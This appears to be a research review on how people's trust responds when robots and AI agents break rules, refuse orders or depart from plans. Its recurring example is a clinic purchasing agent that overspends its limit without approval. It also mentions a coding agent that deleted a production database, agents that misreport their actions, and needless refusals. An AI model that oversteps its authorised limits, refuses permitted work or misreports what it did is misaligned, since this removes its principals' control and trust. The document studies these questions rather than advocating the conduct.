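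People with a good excuse seem to know that others may doubt it. Atlas of Science's *Costly reputation maintenance behavior is a building block of human cooperation* describes a laboratory game in which participants could withhold a resource from a partner, then keep it or throw it away. They threw it away more often when the partner's earlier lack of cooperation justified withholding it than when they had no justification. Other players gave more to those who had thrown it away. Giving up the profit apparently showed that profit had not been the motive. The equivalent at the clinic might be a vendor that refunds its commission on every purchase over the limit.

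### When a broken rule raises trust

Some violations increase trust, and the best evidence comes from experiments on lying. Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, used a game in which a sender sees a coin land heads and tells a receiver how it landed. The receiver has no other information and has to guess the outcome. In the first study, a correct guess paid the sender $2 and the receiver nothing, while a wrong guess paid the sender $1.75 and the receiver $1. By lying, the sender gave up 25 cents so that the receiver could earn a dollar.

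Participants then learned everything the sender had known, including the payoffs, and decided whether to pass money to that sender in a trust game. Any money they passed grew, and the sender could return half or keep it all. The final study added a second game, Rely-or-Verify, in which the partner stated whether the amount of money in a jar was odd or even. Participants could check the statement and earn a guaranteed $1, or rely on it and earn $1.50 if it was true and nothing if it was false.

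| What participants knew about their partner | People | Trusted the liar | Trusted the truth-teller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied to the participant at a cost, or told a selfish truth | 121 | 56% | 32% |
| Did the same to someone else | 257 | 39% | 21% |
| Told a helpful lie that cost the liar nothing or earned a profit, or told a harmful truth | 293 | 63% | 37% |
| Told four helpful lies or four harmful truths (trust game) | 262 | 57% | 40% |
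| Told four helpful lies or four harmful truths (Rely-or-Verify) | 195 | 37% | 57% |

The same history of helpful lies raised trust in the partner's generosity but lowered trust in the partner's word. Levine and Schweitzer call these benevolence-based and integrity-based trust. The manager's decisions involve both kinds. Leaving the agent in charge of the fridge overnight depends largely on whether it will act for the clinic's good. Leaving the account unchecked, on the assumption that the agent will stay within the limit, is closer to relying on someone's word.

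In all five rows, the truth-teller's honesty had left someone worse off. The equivalent at the clinic is an agent that kept to its limit while the vaccines spoiled. An agent that reached the manager, got approval and then paid would be a tougher comparison. Another of the studies, with 312 people, made that kind of comparison by including partners who had helped someone by telling the truth. Participants passed money to 48% of the helpful liars and 47% of the helpful truth-tellers, against about a quarter of the selfish partners of either kind. Lying therefore earned no trust beyond what helping did. When asked about trust directly, participants rated liars slightly lower than truth-tellers, at 3.05 out of 7 against 3.46.

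The last row also looks less severe compared with the pilot study, in which participants knew nothing about their partner's past and only 31% relied on the statement. The helpful liars, at 37%, did no worse than these strangers, but they missed out on the extra trust that four costly truths earned. By analogy, the manager might go back to treating the agent as she did when it was new, without thinking it worse than any other program. Levine has since stated the general lesson more firmly, saying "There's always some cost" to lies of every kind.

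These results seem to conflict with the trolley studies, in which people trusted the partner who stuck to the rule. *Are liars ethical* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014) similarly found that people see prosocial liars as more moral than honest individuals. The difference is probably due to who bears the harm. Pushing the stranger makes one person suffer for the benefit of others, whereas the lies did the other person no harm and sometimes left the liar worse off. The $620 repair resembles the lies because the clinic both paid and benefited. The nurse robot that ignores one patient's request for water to attend to another is closer to the footbridge case, and the thirsty patient may well trust it less.

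Unlike the clinic's manager, participants in the lying experiments also knew exactly what the partner knew and what each choice would pay.

### Employees who break rules to help

Some evidence comes from workplaces, where people have to judge their colleagues without full information. In *Doing the Job Well* (2006), Elizabeth Morrison studied what she called pro-social rule breaking, in which an employee deliberately breaks a formal rule mainly to benefit the organisation or the people it serves. Employees described doing it to work more efficiently, help a colleague or give a customer better service. They were more willing to do it if they had autonomy in their jobs, had co-workers who also broke rules, or were inclined to take risks.

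Good intentions do not seem to protect employees who break rules. In *Breaking Rules for the Right Reasons?* (2012), Dahling and colleagues developed a questionnaire on pro-social rule breaking and compared employees' answers with other people's ratings of their work. Employees who reported more of this behaviour tended to get lower performance ratings from both co-workers and supervisors. Customers who might have been grateful for the rule breaking, such as one given a refund, did not rate the employees.

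This is a correlation, so weaker employees may break more rules, or supervisors may mark down employees they already dislike. Performance ratings also don't measure trust. Still, the explanations above would predict this pattern if raters see the broken rule more clearly than the reason for it. A purchasing agent is in a similar position whenever the bank alert arrives without the temperature log.

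### Tests on machines

Researchers have tested the blame and attribution accounts on machines more directly than the other accounts. Malle and colleagues have asked people to assign blame to robots in moral dilemmas. In Kox and colleagues' military game, ratings of the partner's benevolence fell further after it explained the explosion. Attribution theory would predict this result, since the explanation showed that what might have been an accident was a choice. But few participants would have called that choice justified.

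The theory that breaches of principle damage trust more than failures of ability do has less support. In Alarcon and colleagues' maze game, selfish play did not detectably reduce loans more than poor play did, but the groups were so small that this is only weak evidence against the theory.

Jordan, Everett, Levine and their colleagues asked people to judge other people, so their findings on calculation and helpful lies may not apply to AI systems. The only evidence on lost predictability is weak and comes from the low obedience scores of the refusing robot in Briggs and Wasylyshyn's study.

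Most of these accounts also assume that whoever broke the rule will be much the same next month, which may not be true of software. A person's character changes slowly, so one act can be informative for years, but a vendor can replace an agent's model overnight. After an update, the manager can't be sure that an agent that overspent once would do so again, or that one that kept to its limit all year will still keep to it. However, she could learn almost as much from an overspend by the same version at another clinic as from one at her own.

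## Do people trust a machine more when it refuses a bad order?

Researchers have tested justified refusals by machines more directly than any other justified violation. At the clinic, the comparable event would be the agent refusing the half-awake manager's order to cut power to the vaccine fridge and stop the alarm. In most of these studies, people think better of a machine that refuses than of one that obeys. But nearly all of the studies use written stories or short videos in which the order is plainly bad and the machine is right to refuse.

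### The blocked fire exit

In Briggs and Wasylyshyn's study, 55 unpaid volunteers from two US Navy research centres rated two warehouse robots. The volunteers were mostly men, with an average age of 42. They read that a remote worker was testing the robots to compare them. Both robots first moved a pallet to an empty part of the warehouse. The worker then told each robot to put another pallet in front of an emergency exit. One obeyed, and the other replied, "Sorry, I can't do that because I would be violating safety regulations", and mentioned the exit.

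| Measure | Obedient robot | Refusing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust (0 to 5) | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Moral trust (0 to 5) | 3.46 | 4.26 |
| Reliance intention (1 to 7) | 2.86 | 4.38 |
| "Trustworthy", asked as a single question (0 to 5) | 2.84 | 3.75 |

None of these differences is likely to be due to chance. The gap in reliance intention is the most striking, at about one standard deviation, though 4.38 is only just above the scale's midpoint of 4. The gap was widest on two statements about wanting the robot's help with hard tasks, where the refusing robot scored more than two points higher.

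People seem to have taken the refusal as a sign of skill as much as of principle, which makes sense because the robot had noticed an exit that the remote worker had overlooked or ignored. The refusing robot scored 1.10 points higher on competence and 0.99 higher on ethics, but only 0.15 higher on reliability. On "predictable", it scored 0.76 points lower on an 11-point scale. Those ratings varied so much that the difference could be chance, but Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Trusting a Disobedient Robot*, had found a similar loss in an earlier version of the study. Participants wanted the refusing robot with them on a difficult job, but they didn't want to monitor it any less.

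Refusing the order also disrupted little in the story, because the worker was moving training pallets in a mock exercise and no lorry was waiting to be loaded. Participants may have seen the second order as a trick question that one robot got right. A supervisor with a delivery to finish might have been less impressed by the refusal.

A second study found an even larger preference for refusal. Kuzmenko and Shvai's *When Robots Say No*, from December 2025, is separate from the firefighting robot study of the same title. It presents the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, a simulation for training robots to decide when to obey. To set the simulation's values, the researchers asked 54 people to read ten short stories about a robot given a clearly risky order in a place such as a hospital, laboratory or office. In one, a supervisor tells the robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated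 capacity. Each reader saw one of three robot responses to each order, picked at random.

When the robot obeyed, readers rated their trust in it at 2.84 out of 7. They rated it 6.11 when it refused and voiced concern about someone getting hurt, and 6.20 when it refused and suggested a safer way, such as fetching a dolly for the crate. Readers judged the refusal with a suggestion safer and the one with concern more empathic. They were mostly Ukrainians aged 18 to 24, so the exact scores may not carry over to other groups.

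Every robot that refused in these stories also expressed concern or offered help, so the study can't show how much of the trust came from the refusal itself. The same doubt applies to the warehouse robot, which gave a reason. *Beyond Justification* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2026) has since reported that a refusal may seem more trustworthy if it adds a constructive elaboration to its justification. If so, the agent at the clinic would do better to decline to cut the power and offer to silence the alarm instead.

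### Nurses who will not force medication

The pallet would have endangered anyone who needed the exit, and few people would defend putting it there. Orders in a hospital can be harder to judge. The University of Helsinki's *Can robots have morals?* summarises research in which Michael Laakasuo and colleagues asked people about a doctor who orders a nurse to medicate a patient by force. The nurse was a human in some versions and an advanced robot in others. After a field study with 30 people, the researchers ran four experiments with 2,150 participants in total.

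*Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) reports that people were more accepting of nurses, human or robot, who respected a patient's wishes than of those who followed an order to medicate the patient by force. People accepted forced medication less readily from a robot than from a human, and they judged a robot that refused at least as favourably as a human who refused. The main pattern held regardless of how competent the robot seemed, whether the patient lived or died, and whether the supervision was fully automated.

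People can accept a machine's refusal without trusting the machine, however. *Ethics 4.0* (2023) used a similar dilemma, in which a human or robot carer either accepts a patient's decision to refuse medication or overrides it to protect the patient's health. Participants found a carer who accepted the decision warmer, but less competent and less trustworthy, than one who overrode it.

The two results may differ because one study measured moral acceptance and the other measured trustworthiness. They may also differ because the stories involved different conflicts. In Laakasuo's experiments, the nurse who leaves the patient alone is disobeying a doctor. In *Ethics 4.0*, the carer who leaves the patient alone is doing what the patient asked, and the other carer overrides the patient's instruction for the patient's own good. On that reading, people in both studies favoured some form of disobedience,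 and the second study is a rare hint that overriding a person can raise trust.

Competence probably matters too. The warehouse robot's refusal made it look more competent because spotting hazards is part of moving pallets well. Giving medicine is a large part of a nurse's job, so a carer who leaves a patient untreated can seem kind but bad at the job. The purchasing agent is like the warehouse robot when it keeps the fridge running, since the manager uses it to look after the clinic's supplies.

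### Do machines face a different standard?

People might expect different things of a machine than of a person, so some of the research in the previous section may not apply to machines. The best-known evidence comes from a dilemma set in a coal mine. A train without brakes will kill four miners unless a repairman, or a repair robot, diverts it to a side track where it will kill one. Earlier work had suggested that people blame the human more for diverting the train and the robot more for not diverting it. Malle and Scheutz tested this in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), in three experiments that used drawings of the repairman and the robot.

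The table shows the blame for acting minus the blame for standing back. A positive number means that people blamed the act more.

| Experiment | Participants, all versions | Human | Mechanical-looking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, neutral wording | 633 | +20.1 | −7.4 |
| Second | 941 | +18.1 | +13.4 |
| Third, with drawings | 423 | +17.7 | −5.1 |

The result is consistent for the human but not for the robot. The second experiment failed to replicate the first, and the contrast between human and robot in the third could still be due to chance. In the first experiment, the contrast also disappeared when the story focused on the miner who would die. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) supports the contrast, finding that people in both Japan and the United States judged a robot more harshly than a human for not intervening. On balance, the difference is probably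 real but small.

This finding may not extend to software. Malle and Scheutz also showed some participants a humanoid robot and others a stationary AI with no body. People blamed both more for acting than for not acting, much as they did the human. A purchasing agent has no body either, so the manager may well blame it more for paying the technician than for letting the vaccines spoil.

In the first experiment, people blamed the human more when he diverted the train, but they also rated him higher on a combined scale of trust, reliance, intelligence and popularity. The manager could similarly blame the agent for acting but still be more willing to depend on it.

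A military study by Malle and colleagues, which Sundvall and colleagues describe, is closer to a test of refusal than the mine scenario, where nobody had ordered the repairman or the robot to do anything. In the study, a commander orders either a human pilot or an AI to launch a missile strike that could kill bystanders. People blamed the pilot more for disobeying than for obeying. They blamed the AI equally whether it obeyed or disobeyed, and blamed it less than the pilot for disobeying. Perhaps they thought the pilot owed the chain of command a loyalty that a machine doesn't.

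Sundvall and colleagues then questioned the idea that people simply want machines to save as many lives as possible. In their main story, two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into the water. A lifeguard, human or robot, has time to save either the fisherman or the two motorboaters. The lifeguard acts either way, which removes a weakness of the mine dilemma, where people may dislike a robot that does nothing only because it seems useless.

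In the first experiments, people thought better of a robot that saved the innocent fisherman than of one that saved the two people who had caused the crash. In the opening study, they marked down a robot for saving the two, but not a human who did the same. An online survey of about 19,000 people found the same preference for the robot that saved the fisherman. When everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally to blame, people instead favoured the robot that saved two. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm is most prominent in the story, and that judgments of robots and humans differ most when the decision breaks a norm.

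If that is right, how people judge a rule violation may depend more on how it is presented when a machine commits it than when a person does. A bank alert for $620 draws attention to the spending limit, and a temperature log to the vaccines. Seeing one rather than the other might change the manager's judgment of the agent considerably, but change their judgment of a human assistant very little.

People may also judge machines more by results. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites more than 80 randomised experiments as concluding that people focus on outcomes when judging machines and on intentions when judging humans. It adds that the judgements become more alike when a machine seems to have more agency. People would then tend to judge a machine harshly if it refused for a good reason but the result was bad, as could happen to an agent with a faulty sensor and nothing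 to check it against. However, the nursing-robot experiments count against so simple a rule, because their main result was the same whether the patient lived or died.

People are also uneasy about machines making moral choices at all. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found this in nine studies that included driving, legal, medical and military decisions. In another experiment that Sundvall and colleagues cite, people who watched robot videos saw robots as more of a threat when they learned that the machines could make their own decisions instead of only following commands. Yet the robot that wouldn't block the exit was popular. It cited a safety regulation that people had written and didn't offer a moral opinion of its own, so participants may have seen it as obeying a higher rule instead of deciding for itself.

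### When the refusal is a mistake

Most of these experiments probably make refusals look better than they would in practice, because readers know that the order is bad, the machine only declines to act, and in the warehouse and benchmark studies it never declines a good order.

In real life, the person who gives an order usually thinks it is a good one. Briggs and Wasylyshyn cite research by Malle and Phillips that found people trust a robot more the more closely its decision matches their own moral view. The volunteers at the Navy centres had no stake in where the pallet went. The remote worker who gave the order would have started out disagreeing with the robot, whether he knew the door was permanently sealed or wrongly believed it was.

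A refusal also leaves the next decision to the human. None of the robots in the warehouse or benchmark stories carried out an alternative without asking, for example by stacking the pallet somewhere else. A robot that did so would be deviating from its orders, as the purchasing agent did when it paid the technician. High ratings for a robot that says it could fetch a dolly are only weak evidence that people would welcome one that fetched it without asking.

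The lack of mistaken refusals matters most, because even an accurate machine could make many. Suppose that 10 orders in 1,000 are bad, and that a robot refuses all 10 but also refuses 2% of the 990 good ones. About 20 of its roughly 30 refusals will be wrong. A worker who deals with that robot every day will mostly remember that it wouldn't move things, whereas the participants saw a robot whose only refusal was correct. Briggs and Wasylyshyn warn that the trust people give an ideal refuser may rest on a "precarious peak", and that errors could leave it less trusted than a robot that always obeys. The study reports no results on imperfect refusals, though they were collecting data on them when they published it.

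The benchmark's simulated robots do refuse safe orders, but its trust scores come from a formula, so it doesn't fill this gap. Simulated trust goes up after a safe outcome or an explained refusal, goes down after a safety violation, and otherwise fades. The formula has no penalty for a needless refusal. In one comparison, a simple robot that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold made about one unjustified refusal per episode and ended with an average trust of 0.26 out of 1. A trained robot made about four per episode and ended with 0.98. The trained robot learned to do well under the formula, but its score doesn't measure how a person would feel after four needless refusals.

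Research on warning systems offers a model for the missing experiment. A needless refusal resembles a false alarm, and obeying a dangerous order resembles a missed hazard. Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2019), in *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust*, studied both kinds of error in semi-autonomous driving. A study of refusals could vary them in the same way, giving some participants a robot that refuses too often and others one that refuses too rarely. At the clinic, the agent's first refusal to cut the fridge's power might impress the manager. If it also refuses to switch off an empty fridge for cleaning, she may start bypassing it, and its next refusal will have less effect even if it is right.

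### How to word a refusal

Even a correct refusal can offend the person who receives it. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, showed 58 people videos of a humanoid robot teaching two students to play Battleship. While one student is out of the room, the other asks the robot either to give a hint or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot either asks whether the student should really be making the request or gives a rebuke that ends "It's wrong!"

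Viewers thought the question was about right as a response to the hint request, and the rebuke about right for the wallet request. Only rebuking the student over the hint clearly made the robot less likeable. Viewers found the question too polite for the wallet request, but they liked the robot no less for it. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the gentle side.

A gentle refusal doesn't have to be chummy or vague. In *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024), 31 people acted out a scene in which they asked a robot teammate to do improper things, such as give them a colleague's payment code, shave time off the clock, insult the colleague or play a prank on him. The robot answered each request in four styles, which participants rated from 1 to 7.

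| Style | Part of the robot's reply | Appropriate | Likely to be effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "Your request is unacceptable." | 5.11 | 5.32 |
| Formal | "I am sorry. It is my duty to remind you..." | 5.85 | 5.00 |
| Familiar | "Hey friend, I see you might be getting impatient..." | 4.62 | 4.12 |
| Vague | "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 4.62 | 3.65 |

The formal reply was the most appropriate overall and about as effective as the blunt one. Mott and colleagues recommend bluntness for requests that would do material harm, such as tampering with pay, and formality for social offences. They suggest people may dislike familiar language from a robot because it implies a friendship the robot can't have.

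These studies measured likeability and politeness rather than trust, and the person making the request was always in the wrong. But the clinic's manager has made an honest mistake and needs information more than correction. "I'm sorry, I can't cut the power because the fridge is full of vaccines" would inform her without a reprimand, and it is close to what the warehouse robot said. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues) recommends that a machine with both a moral and a practical reason to refuse always include the moral one.

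A robot that responds to a bad order with a clarifying question can seem to consent to it. Jackson and Williams, in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 29 people a video in which a man tells a robot to knock over a computer, and the robot asks whether he means the one on the left or the one on the right. Another 29 saw the same exchange about inspecting a computer. The first group was more convinced that the robot thought knocking over a computer was acceptable, and more inclined to think so themselves. Both effects were about one standard deviation. The man's order may have caused some of each effect, since no group heard the order without the robot's question.

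If the manager tells the agent to cut the power and the agent asks "Which fridge?", she may reasonably conclude that it sees nothing wrong with the order. If it refuses after she answers, it would then seem to have changed its mind. By asking "Do you want me to cut the power with the vaccines inside?", the agent would raise the problem first and still let her explain that the vaccines expired yesterday. Jackson and Williams proposed testing questions that draw attention to the harm in this way, but did not include any in their experiment.

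## Does explaining a departure from the plan protect trust?

An agent that departs from an agreed plan, unlike one that refuses an order, has usually acted before anyone notices. The clinic's manager found out when her bank alert arrived. By that point, an agent can influence trust mainly through what it says and when. In three experiments close to her situation, a robot did something its human partner did not expect, for a reason most people would accept, and the researchers varied what it said. A good explanation helped in all three, though sooner in some than in others. In the one experiment that also varied the result, a good explanation did not reduce the loss of trust when the decision turned out badly.

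### The dried-up river

The closest test of a justified deviation is *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 82 people, mostly students, went on a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot. The robot led the way to a spot where a helicopter would drop supplies, and participants had to stay close to it and count suspicious barrels along the way. Beforehand, they watched a video of the route, which crossed a river by a bridge. The researchers told them to follow it strictly because the helicopter pilot was working to the same plan.

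A training mission went exactly as the video had shown. In the next mission, the river had dried up, and the robot turned off the route to cross the riverbed. Participants could not see the river from where it turned. The robot told half of them that it had detected a faster route because the river had dried up, and gave the rest no explanation. Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on 11 items, from 1 to 7, before the turn, just after it, near the river, and after learning how the mission had ended.

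Trust held steady when the robot explained and fell when it was silent. Trust in the robot that explained was 1.2 points higher than in the silent one just after the turn, 1.0 higher near the river, and 0.8 higher at the end. Ratings of the robot's ability and integrity followed the same pattern. Ratings of its benevolence barely changed, presumably because nobody thought a robot taking a short cut to the supplies meant them harm. Participants who heard the robot explain didn't report a heavier workload, and they counted the barrels just as well as the others.

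The gap in trust at the end is more informative than its size suggests, because by then on-screen text had told every participant whether the riverbed was dry. The silent robot's partners could therefore work out why it had turned, but they still trusted it less. Learning the reason late seems to have done less for trust than hearing it at the time.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. The robot that explained had also given regular updates throughout both missions, such as that it was turning left or approaching the bridge, whereas the other robot never spoke. Part of the gap may therefore come from having a partner that talks. Kox and colleagues reply that the updates made no difference to trust in training, when everything went to plan. This is reasonable but incomplete, because a voice may start to matter only when something surprising happens. The experiment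 did not include a robot that announced "right turn" without giving a reason, which would have settled the question.

It is also debatable whether the violation was justified. Even when the shortcut worked, it saved only two minutes, and an officer who had agreed the route with a pilot might well have preferred the bridge. Participants seem to have been divided. They rated how closely the robot had kept to the plan at 6.3 out of 7 for the training mission and 3.8 for the real one, with a wide spread. Some may have thought the plan was to get to the supplies quickly. The manager could have the same doubt about the $620, since the agent had a good reason but she might have chosen differently.

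### The hot coffee cup

Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023), in *Explanations and trust*, avoided part of the problem with the talking robot by comparing explanations with each other. They showed 148 people online videos of a robot searching a building. The robot followed the planned path in one video and left it in another. It reported to its human partner after each search, and after the deviation it gave one of four explanations.

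Lyons and colleagues found that trust in the robot fell after it left the path, along with ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity. Trust fell least when the robot explained the deviation by citing something it had noticed in its surroundings.

Stars and Stripes (2020) described videos that the US Air Force Research Laboratory, where Lyons worked, had made for research on the same scenario. In one, the robot says "I detected a hot coffee cup at the new location", which could mean that a person was nearby. In another, it says that it took the route because "I have your best interest in mind". If the experiment used similar wording, the first kind of reason probably worked better because it gave the operator a fact she didn't have, so she could judge for herself whether the detour was worthwhile, while an assurance of good intentions gave her nothing to judge.

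This experiment resembles the clinic case less than the river crossing does, because participants watched a robot instead of working with one, and nothing depended on the search. But its timing is more similar, because the robot explained itself only when it came back, much as the manager gets the agent's log in the morning. Even the best explanation given then only reduced the loss of trust.

Lyons and colleagues also asked participants who was responsible. After the robot deviated from the plan, participants assigned more responsibility to the robot and less to the human. Attribution theory would predict this shift, which makes leaving a plan risky for any system whose users judge it by results. An agent that follows the plan shares responsibility with whoever wrote it. If the vaccines had spoiled while the agent waited for approval, the manager might have blamed her $500 limit. If the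 agent had paid a technician who then broke the fridge, she would probably have blamed the agent. An explanation that points to the surroundings may work partly because it shifts some of the responsibility from the agent to the circumstances.

### The robot that would not come

In *When Robots Say No*, Nicola Webb and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game of about 20 minutes, in which some fires needed both the player and a robot. Halfway through, the player called the robot to one of these fires, but it declined because it was helping someone out of the building. The player couldn't see this. Half the players read the message "I'm busy." The rest read that the robot couldn't come right now because it had to help someone evacuate first. In both versions, the robot came back after 30 seconds and the game continued as before.

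Players rated their current trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at nine points during the game. The recovery fraction is the share of lost trust that later returned, calculated from the players' average ratings.

| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of game | Drop | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 3.85 | 1.95 / 3.85 = 51% |
| Someone needs help evacuating | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 3.21 | 3.15 / 3.21 = 98% |

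Explaining the departure had little immediate effect on the players' trust. Both groups lost between three and four points. The group given the explanation lost slightly less, but with 19 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. By the end, that group had regained almost all the trust it lost, while the other had regained half. The 1.68-point difference in final scores is unlikely to be chance.

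The two messages differed in more than whether they gave a reason. "I'm busy" is curt, and some players may have held the rudeness against the robot. The longer message also ended with "first", which implied that the robot would come afterwards. When it did come, it kept a promise that it had made only to the players who received that message.

A longer questionnaire gives a less encouraging result. Players filled in a 20-item version of the Trust Perception Scale before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.35 points out of 100 in the "I'm busy" group and by 5.79 in the group that heard the reason. The difference is barely half a point, so the questionnaire shows no real advantage to giving the reason, although Webb and colleagues treat it as further support for explaining because only the larger fall was statistically significant. Individual items may be more informative, since ratings of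 whether the robot had integrity and acted as part of the team rose among players who heard the reason and fell among those who didn't. The overall score also has a weak baseline, because players first filled in the questionnaire before the training session, when they could only guess what the robot would be like.

### Why it worked at once by the river and slowly in the fire

Explaining prevented a loss of trust in one game but only sped up the recovery in the other. The most likely reason is that people had lost different amounts by the time the researchers asked about their trust. When the robot turned away from the bridge, its partner had lost nothing yet and might even gain a few minutes. The firefighting player, even after hearing the explanation, still faced a fire that took two to put out. Webb and colleagues suggest that an immediate emotional reaction to rejection may be separate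 from the calmer judgement that follows.

The departures also benefited different people. The short cut served the team's own mission, while the evacuation helped a stranger at the player's expense, like the nurse robot that leaves one patient thirsty to attend to another. The riverbed also came into view a little later, but the player never saw the person the robot was helping.

An explanation's effect may also depend on what it replaced. A robot that silently leaves the route could be malfunctioning, and a reason removes that fear immediately. "I'm busy" is a poor answer, but it shows that the robot received the call and is working on something, so the fuller message had less confusion to clear up. No experiment has varied these differences separately, so the effect of each remains a guess.

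*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) also suggests that keeping trust is easier than rebuilding it. In its model, a person's trust is either high or low and can change after each delivery. When the robot failed and gave a long explanation, high trust had an estimated 0.74 probability of staying high, but low trust had only a 0.10 probability of becoming high. Short explanations were slightly better at keeping trust high but did not repair it. Successful deliveries both kept trust high and repaired it. The robot had no good reason for these failures, but the result helps explain the firefighting game, where trust recovered over several minutes in which the robot did its job. The robot's reason probably made players willing to count its later help in its favour, rather than restoring trust by itself.

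The clinic manager reads about the $620 only after it is gone, so she may trust the agent less at first even if it had a good reason. That reason could still affect how much trust the agent regains over the next month of routine orders.

### Before, during or after

Du, Haspiel and colleagues tested the timing of explanations in *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019). In a driving simulator, 32 people rode in a self-driving car that made unexpected but reasonable moves, such as changing route to avoid traffic. Each person took four drives. The car gave its reason seven seconds before each move in one drive, within a second after it in another, and not at all in a third. In the remaining drive, it announced each move and then asked the driver to approve it.

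Drivers gave the car the highest trust ratings when it explained beforehand. Explaining afterwards had no detectable advantage over saying nothing. Du and colleagues point out that earlier driving studies fit the same pattern. In three of them, the car explained before acting, and people trusted it more or liked it better. In a fourth, the car explained after asking the driver to take over, which improved people's understanding but did not significantly raise their trust.

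The simulator study did not isolate the effect of when explanations were given, because each drive had different events. The car had to change lanes around a truck that stopped abruptly on the drive with explanations afterwards, and it slowed down behind an oversized vehicle on the drive with advance explanations. Some of the difference could reflect how alarming the events were. The car also broke no instruction, so drivers were judging unexpected behavior rather than a rule violation.

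Drivers gave the car that asked permission lower trust ratings than the car that announced its moves, and they thought it less intelligent. Yet when they ranked the four drives by trust, they placed the two about equally. The rating scale included items such as competence and reliability, and a car that can't decide for itself may score lower on those. An agent about to overspend is different because the rule requires it to ask. According to Kox and colleagues, Lyons's team proposed that a robot should either ask before it does something unplanned or act alone only under conditions that people have agreed to in advance.

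The purchasing agent asked the manager twice, but she was asleep. It could still have sent her a message before paying, explaining what it was about to do and why. She would have read it hours after the payment, but possibly before she opened the bank alert. Her trust may depend on whether she gets the explanation before the bad news, regardless of when the agent sent it.

Advance warning also helps little if the action finishes before anyone can respond. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a case in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. A warning seven seconds beforehand would have helped only a developer who was already watching the screen. A useful warning has to come with a pause that suits the situation, which might be twenty minutes for a warming fridge.

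An explanation afterwards still has a purpose. Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024), in *When to Explain?*, studied the timing of explanations with 303 people and an AI system that might be biased. According to *Timing Matters*, explanations beforehand helped people anticipate the bias, explanations afterwards helped them understand what had happened, and their trust was best calibrated when they got both. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review of 59 articles, recommends explaining before the car acts but says the best timing is unsettled.

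Repeating the reason later may also help. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Paul Robinette in which a robot made a mistake and then tried to regain people's trust. In a simulated emergency, more people followed it out of a building if it tried during the emergency than if it had tried earlier, after the mistake. By analogy, the agent might mention the fridge again the next time it asks the manager for a higher limit.

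An explanation given afterwards can also correct one given in advance, which is partly a prediction. The agent may do something else or turn out to be wrong about the facts. *ReUseIt* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, warns that trust can collapse if an agent misreports what it did, based on comments from two participants. Another participant wanted a running commentary while the page was changing, which would at least let users see any mismatch between the agent's account and its actions as it happened.

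### When a good decision turns out badly

The robot at the river made the same choice on every mission. Half the participants read that the riverbed had indeed dried up and that the team had arrived two minutes early. The others read that it had not fully dried up, that quicksand had blocked the crossing, and that the mission had failed. At the end, trust was 1.6 points higher in the groups that read about a success, twice the difference that explaining made at that point.

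Kox and colleagues had expected an explanation to cushion a bad result. They found no sign that it did. Success raised trust and failure lowered it by about the same amount whether or not the robot had said why it turned. If the two effects simply add up, the overall average of 4.5 implies roughly these final scores:

| | Mission succeeded | Mission failed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot explained its turn | 5.7 | 4.1 |
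| Robot stayed silent | 4.9 | 3.3 |

Trust in the robot averaged 5.1 before it left the route. When the robot explained itself and then failed, trust fell by an estimated one point or so. It ended lower than when the robot gave no explanation and happened to succeed, although that difference could be due to chance. Each group had only about 20 people, so the study could also have missed a modest protective effect of explaining.

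The 1.6-point gap is probably slightly too high, because participants whose missions would later succeed already rated the robot as more benevolent before it left the route, when nothing yet distinguished them from the others. Presumably, random assignment happened to put more charitable people in those groups. Only three of the 11 items measure benevolence, so those items alone could account for at most about 0.2 points of the gap, and the remainder is still too large to dismiss.

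Psychologists call this outcome bias. In a 1988 paper that Kox and colleagues cite, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people think better of the reasoning behind a decision when the decision turns out well. Justified violations are especially exposed to this bias because they are defined by what the system could know at the time, before the outcome.

But judging by results isn't always a bias. Suppose half of all purchasing agents check their sensors carefully and half don't. An emergency repair proves worthwhile 90% of the time with a careful agent and 60% of the time with a careless one. After a worthwhile repair, the chance that the manager has a careful agent is 60%. After a wasted one, it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. If she knows only that the repair was wasted, she is right to trust the agent less. But if she can see in the log that the agent compared two thermometers before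 paying, she already knows it was careful, and it would be a mistake to trust it less because of bad luck.

The participants at the river had no such log. They didn't know how the robot had examined the riverbed, and the quicksand suggested that it hadn't looked closely enough. The robot that explained its decision had also told them that the river had dried up, which was untrue. So the experiment does not show how people treat a sound decision that fails only through bad luck. Testing that would require a robot whose evidence participants could inspect and a failure unrelated to its reasoning, such as a helicopter having engine trouble.

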